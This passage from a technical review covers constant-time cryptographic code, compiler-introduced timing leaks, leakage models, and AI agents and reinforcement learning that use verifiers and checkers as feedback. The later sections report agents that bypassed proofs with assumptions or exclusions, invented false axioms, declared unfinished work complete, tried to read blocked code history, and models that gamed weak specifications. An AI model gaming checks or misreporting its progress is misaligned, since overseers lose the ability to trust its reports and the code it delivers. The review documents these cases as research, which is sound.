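Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support*, an August 2025 proposal to the LLVM developers, shows that Clang compiles this code for x86-64 into a program that tests the bit, jumps ahead if it is 0, and otherwise loads 1,665. The program does this 256 times, so its branch record contains the whole secret message.

A tool that analyses the source code will report that this function is constant-time, which is true of the source code. Even examining the binary can miss a leak. As Brumley notes, some analysts first run a decompiler, which translates machine code into more readable code, and popular decompilers optimise the code as they translate it. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues showed that this optimisation can remove the branch the analyst is looking for. A scorer for AI-written code therefore has to test the compiled program itself, built with the same compiler, version and flags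 its users will have.

A compiler with a proof that it preserves constant time, like the one for an older version of Jasmin, would rule out such surprises, but the major C libraries don't use one. Many developers instead write the critical selections in assembly language, separately for each kind of processor. Trail of Bits proposed to replace this with a new built-in function for Clang:

```
result = __builtin_ct_select(cond, a, b)
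```

Clang translates the call into a special instruction in the intermediate representation. InstCombine, loop unswitching and the other passes must leave this instruction alone. The back end then produces a conditional move on x86-64, the equivalent instruction on 64-bit Arm, or mask arithmetic on processors that have neither.

Some LLVM developers thought this didn't go far enough. Eli Friedman argued that the compiler also has to control every other instruction that touches a secret, which would require a secret type in the intermediate representation. He estimated that suppressing one or two optimisations would probably fix 99% of the problems, but doubted that users of a cryptography feature would be happy with that. Another participant replied that people who write cryptography in C already put up with all of the problems and would be thrilled to have 99% of them solved. Friedman (2025)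 was still "generally skeptical of this approach" when he reviewed the code for *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* in November.

Simon Tatham, the developer of the terminal program PuTTY, gave another reason to want secret types. They would also catch leaks that the programmer wrote by mistake, whereas the new function protects only code whose author knew to use it.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (December 2025) reports that in early tests the function stayed constant-time at every optimisation level tried. Trail of Bits' own engineers built the project, and partners at ETH Zurich ran the tests. Trail of Bits had also acknowledged that on some targets, such as RISC-V, later passes might still turn the mask arithmetic into branches.

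The Clang part of the function was still an open proposal on 22 May 2026, and its own test was failing, according to an automated test report from LLVM (2026). The function is also missing from the release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 and from the draft notes for LLVM 24 and the matching version of Clang. Ordinary releases therefore seem to lack it, and developers who need a reliable select still depend on assembly code, compiler flags and tests of each binary.

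### Instructions that take longer for some numbers

A compiled program whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets can still leak them through the time a single instruction takes. ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, does its arithmetic modulo 3,329, and many implementations divided a secret number by this public constant. Division is slow, so compilers usually replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift. For every whole number *n* up to 150,000, for instance, *n*/3,329 and *n* × 80,636/2^28 are equal after rounding down, and dividing by 2^28 is just a right shift by 28 bits.

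With some settings, however, compilers kept the division instruction, whose running time on Intel processors depends on the numbers involved. The KyberSlash attack exploits this, and it affected a large share of Kyber implementations, including the designers' own. Brumley notes that the mistake keeps recurring. In 2026 it was found in RustCrypto's implementation of the signature standard ML-DSA (CVE-2026-22705).

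A check limited to branches and memory addresses passes this code, and LLVM's constant-time select wouldn't help because it doesn't cover division. To search for the problem at scale, the KyberSlash researchers combined Valgrind's marking of secret data with an extended list of variable-time instructions.

Multiplication can leak too. Brumley describes older 32-bit Arm chips whose multipliers stop early when one of the numbers has leading zero bytes, so a multiplication takes between two and five clock cycles.

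Newer processors offer a partial remedy in the timing modes that Jasmin's optional check relies on. Arm's is called data-independent timing (DIT), and Intel's is called data operand independent timing mode (DOITM). These modes must be switched on. Tatham (2025), reviewing the code for *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, pointed out that on Arm the new select's guarantee can depend on DIT being on while the program runs. The compiler doesn't switch it on.

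There are practical reasons for leaving it to the programmer. According to Trail of Bits, not every Arm or Intel processor has these modes, and changing them requires operating-system privileges, for instance to write to a special register on x86. On Arm, trying to set DIT can crash a program if the processor doesn't support it. Changing the mode may also take time, so Tatham would rather turn it on once for a group of cryptographic operations than in each small function. The compiler must still not move a calculation with a secret to a point before the program turns the mode on, because the calculation would then run unprotected. Trail of Bits therefore tells LLVM to treat its select as an operation with side effects, which other passes may not reorder.

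Other processor features fall outside the usual leakage models. One is speculative execution, which Spectre attacks exploit. Another is frequency scaling, in which a processor lowers its clock speed when it draws too much power. Because the power it draws depends slightly on the data it processes, the same instructions can take longer for one secret than for another.

Apple's M1 and M2 chips have a prefetcher that looks for values in memory that resemble addresses and fetches the data stored there before the program accesses it. One participant in the LLVM discussion warned that it can act on secret data that the program isn't using, if the program reads public data stored nearby. He proposed keeping secrets in separate memory that is inaccessible except while the program is working on them. Neither a typing proof nor a trace comparison accounts for the prefetcher's accesses, because the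 program doesn't make them.

### Five meanings of "constant time"

Researchers and library developers have used several models of what an attacker can see, and Brumley compares five of them:

| Model | What it allows | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter, 2004–2005 | Secret addresses, but no secret branches | Cache attacks on AES and RSA |
| Traditional, 2004–2006 | Neither | Compilers that add branches, and variable-time instructions |
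| Intel's scatter-gather, 2005 | Secret positions within a cache line | Attacks that detect the position |
| OpenSSL, 2019 | Leaks that only someone on the same machine can observe | Most cache attacks are outside its scope |
| BoringSSL, 2025 | Secret branches and addresses while handling inputs of variable length | Private-key loading |

The program counter model came from smart cards, which had no cache, so every memory access took the same time. The paper that introduced the model warned that this assumption wouldn't hold on other processors. When developers moved the same kind of code to PCs, attackers could learn which table entries a program had read by timing the cache.

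Intel's engineers wanted to keep fast table lookups in RSA. A cache stores memory in lines, typically of 64 bytes, and the attacks known in 2005 revealed only which lines a program had used. The engineers therefore spread the table entries out so that every lookup touches the same lines, and the secret determines only the position within each line. The model treats all address bits as public except the lowest log₂ δ, where δ is the line size in bytes, so with 64-byte lines the lowest six bits may depend on the secret.

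Three research groups had warned against assuming that attackers cannot distinguish accesses within a cache line, and attacks proved them right. Some processors divide each cache line into banks, and simultaneous requests to the same bank delay each other. The CacheBleed attack used these delays to recover an RSA key from OpenSSL, which contained Intel's code. A later attack, PortSmash, distinguished branches whose targets lay within the same cache line.

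Brumley concludes that every relaxation of the traditional model has eventually been exploited. This fits the program counter and scatter-gather models, but "exploited" is too strong for BoringSSL's model, where he demonstrates a measurable leak but knows of no practical use for it. The traditional model has also failed. Its ban on secret-dependent branches and addresses is sound, but compilers can undo it, and the model needs the extra rule about variable-time instructions.

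### Leaks that a standard requires

Most constant-time models cover cryptographic operations such as encryption and signing. Programs that use these operations also have to read keys, check formats and report errors, and the standards for these tasks sometimes prescribe steps that are hard to carry out in constant time. Brumley argues that this is why libraries that share no code often leak in the same way.

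Padding checks are the oldest example. An RSA message is shorter than the number that RSA encrypts, so the PKCS#1 v1.5 standard fills the gap with padding in a fixed format. After decryption, the receiver checks the format and rejects the message if it is wrong. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker can decrypt a message by sending many altered versions of its ciphertext and noting which ones the receiver accepts. Each accepted version narrows down what the original message can be.

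Hiding the error message doesn't solve the problem if the two cases take different amounts of time. Under version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, servers should carry on with a random secret when the padding is wrong. The ROBOT attack showed that this countermeasure created new leaks, because it was hard to make the two cases look alike. Another group then identified nine variations of the attack on TLS software that already had protections. A 2002 standard for encrypting XML documents used the same padding, four years after Bleichenbacher's paper, and recreated the flaw.

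The Lucky Thirteen attack exploited the order of operations in older versions of TLS. The receiver decrypts a message, removes the padding, and then computes a checksum to detect tampering. The time needed to compute the checksum depends on how much data remains, so it reveals whether the padding was valid. Nearly every TLS implementation had this problem because they all followed the same specification.

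Some standards require code to shorten secrets. In the Diffie–Hellman method, two parties compute a shared secret number, and versions of TLS before 1.3 require them to remove its leading zero bytes before deriving keys from it. About one random number in 256 begins with a zero byte, and the shortened number can take less time to process. The Raccoon attack used this timing difference. The SSH protocol for remote logins has the same rule, but the Raccoon researchers couldn't exploit it there because SSH uses new keys for every session.

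Programs often store private keys in base64, a text format that represents data with 64 ordinary characters. A decoder usually looks up each character's value in a table, so the addresses it reads depend on the key. Researchers found this leak in OpenSSL, MbedTLS, Botan, Mozilla's NSS and GNU Nettle. An attacker who observed a library loading an RSA private key once could recover part of the key, however carefully the library carried out its RSA arithmetic.

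The base64 standard doesn't require a lookup table. In 2017, before either of the published attacks, BoringSSL's developers replaced theirs with arithmetic that checks which range a character falls in, because base64-encoded files sometimes contain private keys. A base64 library can therefore follow both the standard and the constant-time policy, which is much harder for padding checks that have to end in an error.

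### Loading a private key

Brumley used these cases to decide where to look for new leaks, and found one in the code that loads elliptic-curve private keys. On the curve P-384, a private key is a number of up to 384 bits. The standard format is exactly 48 bytes, with leading zeros if necessary. OpenSSL and BoringSSL also accept shorter versions without the zeros. Their code processes only the bytes it is given, so shorter keys load faster.

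He measured the effect by making keys of 33 different lengths, from 128 to 384 bits, and timing 1,000 loads of each on one desktop computer. He also tried a defence for BoringSSL in which a second thread loads a fixed full-length key alongside the real one. The function returns only when both loads have finished, so it no longer returns early for a short key.

| | OpenSSL | BoringSSL | BoringSSL with the defence |
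|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the length in one measurement | 0.003 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.006 bits |
| Measurements to make a short key more likely than not | About 1,000 | About 10 | About 100,000 |
| Measurements to be 99.9% sure | About 10,000 | About 50 | About 1,000,000 |

The first row is the mutual information between the length and the time. With 33 equally common lengths, it could be at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits. The other rows more realistically assume an attacker knows that 255 out of 256 random keys have the full length, and so needs evidence that outweighs those odds to conclude that a key is shorter.

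BoringSSL leaked about 200 times as much information per measurement as OpenSSL, although its developers, unlike OpenSSL's, aim to protect against attackers on the same machine. BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the leak but made no change, because nobody knows how many short keys are in use and rejecting them could break existing systems. They also explained that their constant-time promise covers only inputs of fixed width. Brumley objects that a simple defence raised the number of measurements needed by a factor of 10,000, even though the defence still violates the traditional model.

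The leak reveals very little. A key that is one byte short has a top byte of zero, and further measurements only make the attacker surer of that. If an attack worked only on short keys, the attacker could assume without measuring anything that a key was short, and be right once in 256 times. Brumley sees little or no practical relevance in the leak. His experiment is more useful as evidence that a strict written model doesn't guarantee strict behaviour in the code around it.

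### From violation to attack

The cases in this section range from faults that nobody has tried to exploit to full recovery of a key:

| Leak | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Compiler-added leaks in five libraries | Schneider and colleagues didn't assess this |
| A branch that Microsoft's 2015 compiler added to Curve25519 | Recover the whole private key with modest computing power |
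| Scatter-gather lookups in OpenSSL's RSA (CacheBleed) | Recover the private key from the same machine |
| Base64 decoding of RSA keys | Recover part of the key from one loading |
| Less than one bit of each ECDSA nonce (LadderLeak) | Recover the private key after about 2^33 signatures, with cache measurements on the same machine |
| The top bit of a secret number in OpenSSL's division | No known use |
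| The length of an elliptic-curve private key | No known use |

The Curve25519 case shows that a compiler can introduce an exploitable leak. The code multiplied secret numbers by a constant whose upper half was zero, and the compiled version contained a branch that depended on the secret. LadderLeak shows that even a very small leak can be dangerous. Each signature reveals less than one bit about a number that the program uses only once, but an attacker can combine billions of signatures.

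Library developers have to decide which violations need an urgent fix, and OpenSSL's policy is the narrowest. Until 2019 the project issued public vulnerability notices for some attacks that require access to the same machine, including CacheBleed, but it had no written rule for choosing them. Its present policy excludes these attacks, along with physical ones such as measuring a chip's power consumption. According to Brumley, the project's reasons are that each notice takes up a good deal of developers' time and creates work for everyone who distributes the library, especially for versions with a US government certification known as FIPS, which are hard to change. The project therefore gives priority to attacks that can be carried out remotely or with few resources.

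This policy leaves out most cache attacks, which matter to anyone who shares a processor with strangers, as cloud customers often do. But it covers what an attacker could gain from the whole system, so it can include leaks from padding checks and key formats, which a model of isolated cryptographic functions omits.

The two approaches conflicted over CVE-2025-27587. On PowerPC processors, the time that OpenSSL takes to create an ECDSA signature depends on part of the secret nonce. But the timings for different nonces overlap heavily, even in measurements taken on the machine itself, and it is unclear how an attacker could separate them. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of vulnerabilities, listed the leak anyway. OpenSSL disputed the entry because the leak fell outside its written policy.

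## AI agents that receive these checks as feedback

Library developers who hadn't tried constant-time tools most often blamed a lack of time. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself, is less limited by time. It can run a check after every change, read the warnings and rewrite the code until they stop. Whether the code is then secure depends on what the check covers and whether the agent fixed the code or silenced the warnings some other way.

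### Repairing leaks one line at a time

In *ZeroLeak*, Tol and Sunar (2023) built an early version of this loop around Microwalk, which compares traces from runs with different secrets. For each leak, a script turns Microwalk's report into an instruction that gives the line and the kind of leak, and a model returns a new version of the function. If the new version doesn't compile or fails its functional tests, the script prompts the model again. Once a version passes, Microwalk checks the compiled program again. The instructions have to be specific because a model told only to make code "constant-time" may interpret this as meaning that the running time shouldn't grow with the size of the input.

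Tol and Sunar tested nine models on 17 short functions from earlier papers. The functions contained 18 leaks through branches or memory addresses. With up to five attempts per leak, GPT-4 repaired 17, GPT-3.5 repaired 11 and Meta's LLaMA 2 repaired nine. One of Google's models returned a table lookup unchanged except for a new comment describing it as constant-time. The code failed the check because Microwalk examines the program's behavior, which comments don't affect.

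GPT-4 also repaired 117 of 127 known leaks in three popular JavaScript libraries in about 90 minutes, though it added one new leak. It had more trouble with its own code. When Tol and Sunar asked it to write the AES cipher in C, it used table lookups that depended on secret data, and the loop couldn't repair one of the five leaking functions.

None of these repairs comes with a proof. Unit tests checked that the short functions still worked, and Microwalk tested branches and addresses but not variable-time instructions such as division. Two of the 17 functions compare 16-byte strings, where testing with random secrets usually misses the leak, so a pass there is weak evidence that the repair removed it.

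A repair can also break the program. The paper prints a patch by GPT-4 for an OpenSSL function that was open to a Spectre attack. The patch computes a mask that is 0 for a valid request and all 1 bits for an invalid one, and then sets each output like this:

```
output = (new & mask) | (old & ~mask)
```

With a mask of 0, the result is `old`, so a valid request leaves the outputs unchanged when it should change them. Tol and Sunar nevertheless describe the masking as keeping the function correct. Leak detectors don't check for such mistakes, so a repair loop also needs functional tests that cover every output.

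Agents now have better tools for this work. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis* is a set of instructions for coding agents. The agent compiles the code, searches the machine code for variable-time instructions, and then decides which of them operate on secrets. The model uses its own judgement for that last step, whereas Valgrind would follow the marked data. The first two steps can find real leaks. RustSec, a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, records that an analyser of compiled code found the secret-dependent division in an ML-DSA implementation, in a function that signing uses to split numbers into high and low parts. But no one seems to have repeated Tol and Sunar's experiment with 2026 models, so it is unknown how often these models succeed at repairing timing leaks.

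### Writing code for a prover

In the ZeroLeak experiments, the model mostly repaired short pieces of existing code. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a much larger project at the German security company secunet, where agents wrote cryptographic and network software from scratch. They used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that is designed for proofs. SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns claims about the code into proof obligations, which are mathematical statements that automatic solvers try to prove. An obligation might be that an addition never overflows, or that a function computes a given formula.

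The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent reads a standard and writes tests, contracts (what each function requires and guarantees), code and loop invariants. It then runs GNATprove and works through the failures, trying simple fixes first, such as a tighter number range. After each project it adds what it learned to a file of instructions for the next one. A human supervisor gives general direction and reviews the results, but writes no code or proofs.

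GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations for about 78,000 lines of code, although 5,039 of those obligations belong to a data structure that a person had written. A full run of the prover takes hours. The solvers could not prove a few obligations, including one about rearranging bits in AES, so the agent proved these in the Isabelle proof assistant.

For most of the modules, the proofs only rule out run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array. They don't show that the code computes the right function, and two serious errors remained after the proofs succeeded. In FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, the agent always encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test inputs for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In SSH, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. The opening handshake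 appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when secunet connected the program to OpenSSH.

None of these proofs covers timing, so secunet added a pass/fail check that uses TIMECOP, which tracks marked secrets as the code runs, and dudect, which compares running times. If the code fails, the agent gets the result and has to try again.

| Module | What GNATprove proved | Constant-time gate | Other tests |
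|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Correct results | Passed | Published test inputs |
| X25519 and Ed25519 (elliptic curves) | Correct results, for X25519 | Passed | Published test inputs |
| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM (key agreement) | No run-time errors | Passed | Published test inputs |
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (hash functions) | Correct results | No result | Published test inputs |
| ML-DSA, XMSS and LMS (signatures) | No run-time errors | No result | Published test inputs, and other implementations for XMSS and LMS |
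| TLS, SSH and IKEv2 (network protocols) | No run-time errors | No result | Connections to other implementations |
| Certificate authority | No run-time errors, and correct parsing | No result | Unit tests |

Results are missing for some of the code where leaks are most likely. The protocol software is at risk because of padding and key formats, and ML-DSA because of its division step. ML-DSA signing also uses rejection sampling, so a TIMECOP test of it needs extra declassifications.

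A pass is also hard to interpret. Philipp says that the gate validates constant-time behaviour but doesn't prove it, and doesn't state which inputs the tests used, how many measurements dudect made or which compiler settings applied. Since the supervisor wrote no code, the agent presumably also wrote the annotations that mark data as secret for TIMECOP. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both, and says that secunet didn't audit the generated tests separately.

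### How the agents evaded the prover

While writing the first version of ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some of the proof obligations. It bypassed them with `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and secunet added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then marked many parts of the code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof.

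Secunet enforces its rules through the instructions and human review. Philipp argues against a blanket ban on excluding code from the proof, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside it.

Philipp's main lesson is that "an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on." The SSH error fits this well, since nobody had stated the correct field order as something to prove. The evidence about timing is weaker. Philipp doesn't say how many leaks the gate caught, and secunet didn't compare code written with the gate to code written without it, so the gate may have removed many leaks, or the agents may already have known the usual constant-time methods.

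The paper's estimate that the method cuts supervision effort by a factor of 20 to 40 rests on a single comparison. A junior developer took about six weeks to write FrodoKEM in SPARK and prove it free of run-time errors, and the supervisor spent about six hours directing an agent through the same task. Six weeks is roughly 240 working hours, which gives the factor of 40. Philipp gets the lower figure by also counting review and the work on the agent's instructions, and calls the comparison "illustrative only". It is little evidence of how much effort constant-time code takes, because neither the developer nor the agent proved anything about timing.

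### From rules to gates

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) ran into the same kind of evasion in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* and dealt with it more thoroughly. Their system, CryptoProver, writes proofs for existing Rust code. Its main target was curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses and that people had already verified by hand. The proof checker, Verus, accepts a placeholder called `admit()` in place of a missing proof.

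In an early test, Sun and colleagues replaced all the library's proofs with placeholders, leaving 1,178 open obligations. An agent worked on them for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452 and reported that 97.1% of the library's proof obligations now held. Sun and colleagues audited the result by hand and found that 11 of the "proofs" rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. One axiom amounted to the claim that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in other modules.

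In a fresh session, the same model produced valid proofs of corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. Every invented axiom that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier output.

The agent had been working under three rules: don't change the specification, don't add axioms, and don't break other modules. A program enforced the ban on changing the specification, and the agent never broke it in 451 rounds of work. The other two rules appeared only in the prompt, and the agent broke both. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced such rules with gates, which are programs that inspect the files and the agent's commands after each round. CryptoProver has eight:

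| What the gate requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fewer open obligations than before | Claiming progress without making any |
| No new axioms | Assuming the result |
| Specifications identical to the originals | Proving something weaker |
| All edited files and the surrounding module still pass Verus | Breaking other proofs |
| No changes to the checker or its settings | Weakening the check |
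| No commands that read old versions of the code | Copying the original proof |
| No changes to files marked as frozen | Altering the trusted library |
| No more `assume` statements or unchecked functions than before | Skipping the proof |

The last gate covers close equivalents of both evasions at secunet. It may also answer Philipp's objection to a blanket ban, because it permits existing exclusions and rejects only new ones. For software written from scratch, a person could approve a list of exclusions and have a program enforce it. The same approach would suit declassifications in constant-time code.

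### What CryptoProver proved

In the main experiment, people supplied the contracts of the library's public functions, the basic definitions, and a trusted library of facts with 48 axioms. They also divided the work and chose its order. The agent had to invent the intermediate statements that connect the contracts to the trusted facts, and prove them all. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, this took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Verus then accepted the whole library. The older Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

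CryptoProver then verified RustCrypto's ChaCha20 cipher code, an implementation nobody had verified before. Sun and colleagues wrote the formal specification, and Opus 4.8 completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14. The result covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use vector instructions.

Sun and colleagues also ran Fable 5 on the main task without CryptoProver's gates, special tools or control program. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported the task as finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. Its last completed checks, on individual modules, had passed, but it quit while the check of the whole library was still running. The logs also record 38 attempts to look through the code's history and five to fetch material, all of which the sealed test environment blocked.

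There was only one run of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Sun and colleagues also tuned the gates on the same library, and they warn that the gates stop only the evasions they were designed for. The original verification took three people five months. Comparing that directly with the 11.4 hours would overstate the time saved, because the five months are calendar time, not working hours, and the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent preparing the contracts and the order of work.

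The proofs show that both libraries compute what their specifications require. Sun and colleagues state that the proofs don't cover constant-time execution or other side channels. CryptoProver also left the executable code unchanged, so any existing timing leak remains.

### Models without feedback

A benchmark from March 2026 tests models on similar proofs without letting them run the checker. It contains 2,284 theorems from Amazon's s2n-bignum library. For each one, the model gets a formal statement and one attempt to write a proof for HOL Light. The best published result, by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at its high-effort setting, is 121 correct proofs, or 5.3%. About two-thirds of its answers weren't valid proof scripts, so HOL Light couldn't try them. The model solved none of the 859 problems that asked for a proof that a whole assembly routine is correct.

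Models have improved since then, and an agent that could run HOL Light would at least catch the invalid scripts. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what a current agent could do with feedback. It also doesn't measure skill at constant-time proofs, because none of its five categories is for constant-time theorems. The categories are general lemmas, facts about bits, facts about the processor's state, functional correctness on Arm, and functional correctness on x86.

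Such a checker can be slow. The benchmark's time limit for a single proof ranges from two minutes to three hours, based on how long the human-written proofs took. The scoring program compares the number of axioms before and after each proof and labels any answer that adds one as cheating. No answer in the published results got that label.

For ordinary programs that use cryptography, the choice of checker matters even more. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt data. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. The most common reason was a call to a library function that doesn't exist, which an agent would have seen in the compiler's error message.

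Elsayed and colleagues ran two checkers on the 56 programs. The general-purpose analyser CodeQL raised two alarms, both false, because it flagged an array of zeros as a hard-coded value even though the program later fills the array with random bytes. A checker they had written for cryptographic code found problems in 32 programs (57%), and they confirmed all its findings by hand.

The flaws behind the 57% figure are mostly moderate. All 32 programs crash if an operation such as decryption fails, but only two had a critical flaw. One contained a fixed key, and the other used the same nonce for two encryptions, which can reveal how the messages are related and let an attacker forge new ones. CodeQL missed both, so the finding that general-purpose analysis overlooked serious cryptographic flaws is based on only two programs. The specialised checker also missed four of 18 known flaws in a separate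 set.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Elsayed and colleagues set the models to choose their most likely output every time, so the ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt were probably much alike. The models are now old, and their compile rate in particular is a poor guide to that of current models.

One of the four prompts listed common security mistakes and told the model to avoid them. With that prompt, 28% of the programs compiled, compared with 35% for a plain request. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how such requests affect the security of Python code. Asking for secure code reduced some flaws but didn't reliably eliminate them.

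Elsayed and colleagues didn't prove anything about the programs or test whether they encrypted correctly. They didn't examine timing either, because none of their checker's nine rules covers it. The programs call an existing library for encryption, so their timing depends mostly on that library, not on the code the models wrote.

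## Can these checks serve as training rewards?

Using a checker's verdict as a training reward changes the model itself, whereas an agent that uses the checker for feedback changes only its program. Training can therefore make the model repeat an evasion that worked once. No published training run appears to have rewarded a model for constant-time code or any other form of noninterference, so we can judge such a reward only from experiments with other rewards and from the tools' measured speed and accuracy.

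### Rewards from program analysis

In the closest experiment, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models to avoid weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Their detector searches the program text for paths that carry untrusted input to a database call without a safe step, such as a parameterised query. This is flow analysis in Denning's tradition, but it protects the database from the attacker's data instead of hiding a secret from an observer, and it doesn't compare runs of the program.

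The reward for a program that runs was

α × (1 if the detector finds nothing, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of unit tests passed)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Programs that didn't run scored −1. To see what each part contributed, Yao and colleagues also trained models on each part alone. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 85 database tasks that it hadn't trained on:

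| Reward | Passes all unit tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Unit tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Both | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on unit tests alone, with no reward for security, made the code work more often but removed nearly all of its protection against injection. Rewarding security alone also failed in an early run on another dataset, where the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

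The 100% scores are weaker evidence than they look. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, points out that the same detector supplied the reward and graded the results. The model may partly have learned what the detector classifies as safe. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) also combined a reward for working code with a security score, but its analyser flagged nothing in a small evaluation, so the experiment gives no evidence that the security score helped.

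### Rewards from a program verifier

A verifier that proves programs correct is closer to the tools that prove code constant-time. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on DafnyBench, a collection of mostly small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. For each of 626 training tasks, the model received a specification and had to write the code and the annotations needed for the proof, such as loop invariants. It could run the verifier and revise its program for up to 20 turns.

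An integrity audit compared the specification in each submission with the original and looked for statements that tell Dafny to accept something without proof. The scores put cheating below honest failure:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Statement accepted without proof | −2 or lower |

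A partial proof's score was the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that it met. Ma and colleagues fixed the list of obligations before the model began, so the model couldn't raise its score by choosing easy things to prove.

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model went from solving 66.1% of 124 held-out tasks to 93.5%. With an all-or-nothing reward and the same settings otherwise, it reached 71.0%. Partial credit helps because an all-or-nothing reward gives no guidance when every attempt at a task fails. A second model, which Ma and colleagues had trained to complete proofs and then frozen, accounted for 4.8 points of the gain. They chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on the held-out tasks, which slightly inflates all the trained results.

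The audit was needed because early in training 10% to 45% of submissions failed it, depending on model size. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to nearly zero. In one episode the specification was impossible to meet, so the model added an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation held. The audit caught this, and on the next turn the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

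An audit of this kind can't help if the original specification is weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks. A verified program scored 1, a program that compiled but didn't verify scored 0.1, and anything else scored 0, including programs that changed the specification.

| Training step | Training reward | Validation reward |
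|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.022 |
| 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan interprets the divergence after step 430 as overfitting, which is plausible after 13 passes through the same tasks. The fall in validation reward is small enough to be chance on 265 tasks, but validation reward clearly did not match the large rise in training reward.

The model had also earned some of its high scores without solving the problem. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer be at least zero, so the model returned 0 and received full marks. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan then filtered a larger set of 2,334 tasks, removing about half because they were too easy or had poor specifications. In a new run on the remaining tasks, validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A larger model,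 which could make up to four attempts and saw the verifier's messages after each failure, did better, raising its share of verified held-out tasks from 5.4% to 31.1%.

### Training against faulty checkers

The researchers in these experiments couldn't measure exactly how far the reward was from what they wanted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where this can be measured. A small program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model has to explain which features led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a second program can work out the right explanations exactly. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against deliberately damaged scorers and used the second program to measure the true quality of its explanations. The model scored 0.731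 before training.

| Scorer used for training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
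| Doesn't know one of the policy's rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |

When the scorer didn't penalise irrelevant features, the model learned to list nearly all of them. In one run, this scorer gave the final explanations a score of 0.940, but their true score was 0.667. The scorer that checked only the decision soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The scorer with a missing rule did little harm because it still ranked most explanations in the right order.

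Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic scorers, which overrate answers, do more harm than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (interval 1.7 to 7.3). In absolute terms, though, the 15% random errors did about as much damage as the scorer that allowed irrelevant features. With ten features, errors at that rate affect about 80% of explanations. The difference had the same direction in a second implementation, but the damage from irrelevant features was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 instead of about 0.22. Five planned attempts to explain this failed. The experiment also used explanations, not code, so it supports a warning about optimistic checkers but doesn't show how much harm one would do.

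### How checker errors change the reward

Many training methods, including the one that Ma and colleagues used, compare several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

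Suppose a model writes eight string comparisons that all give correct answers. Two are constant-time and six leak. The checker raises a false alarm on one of the constant-time programs and misses one of the leaks:

| Program | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
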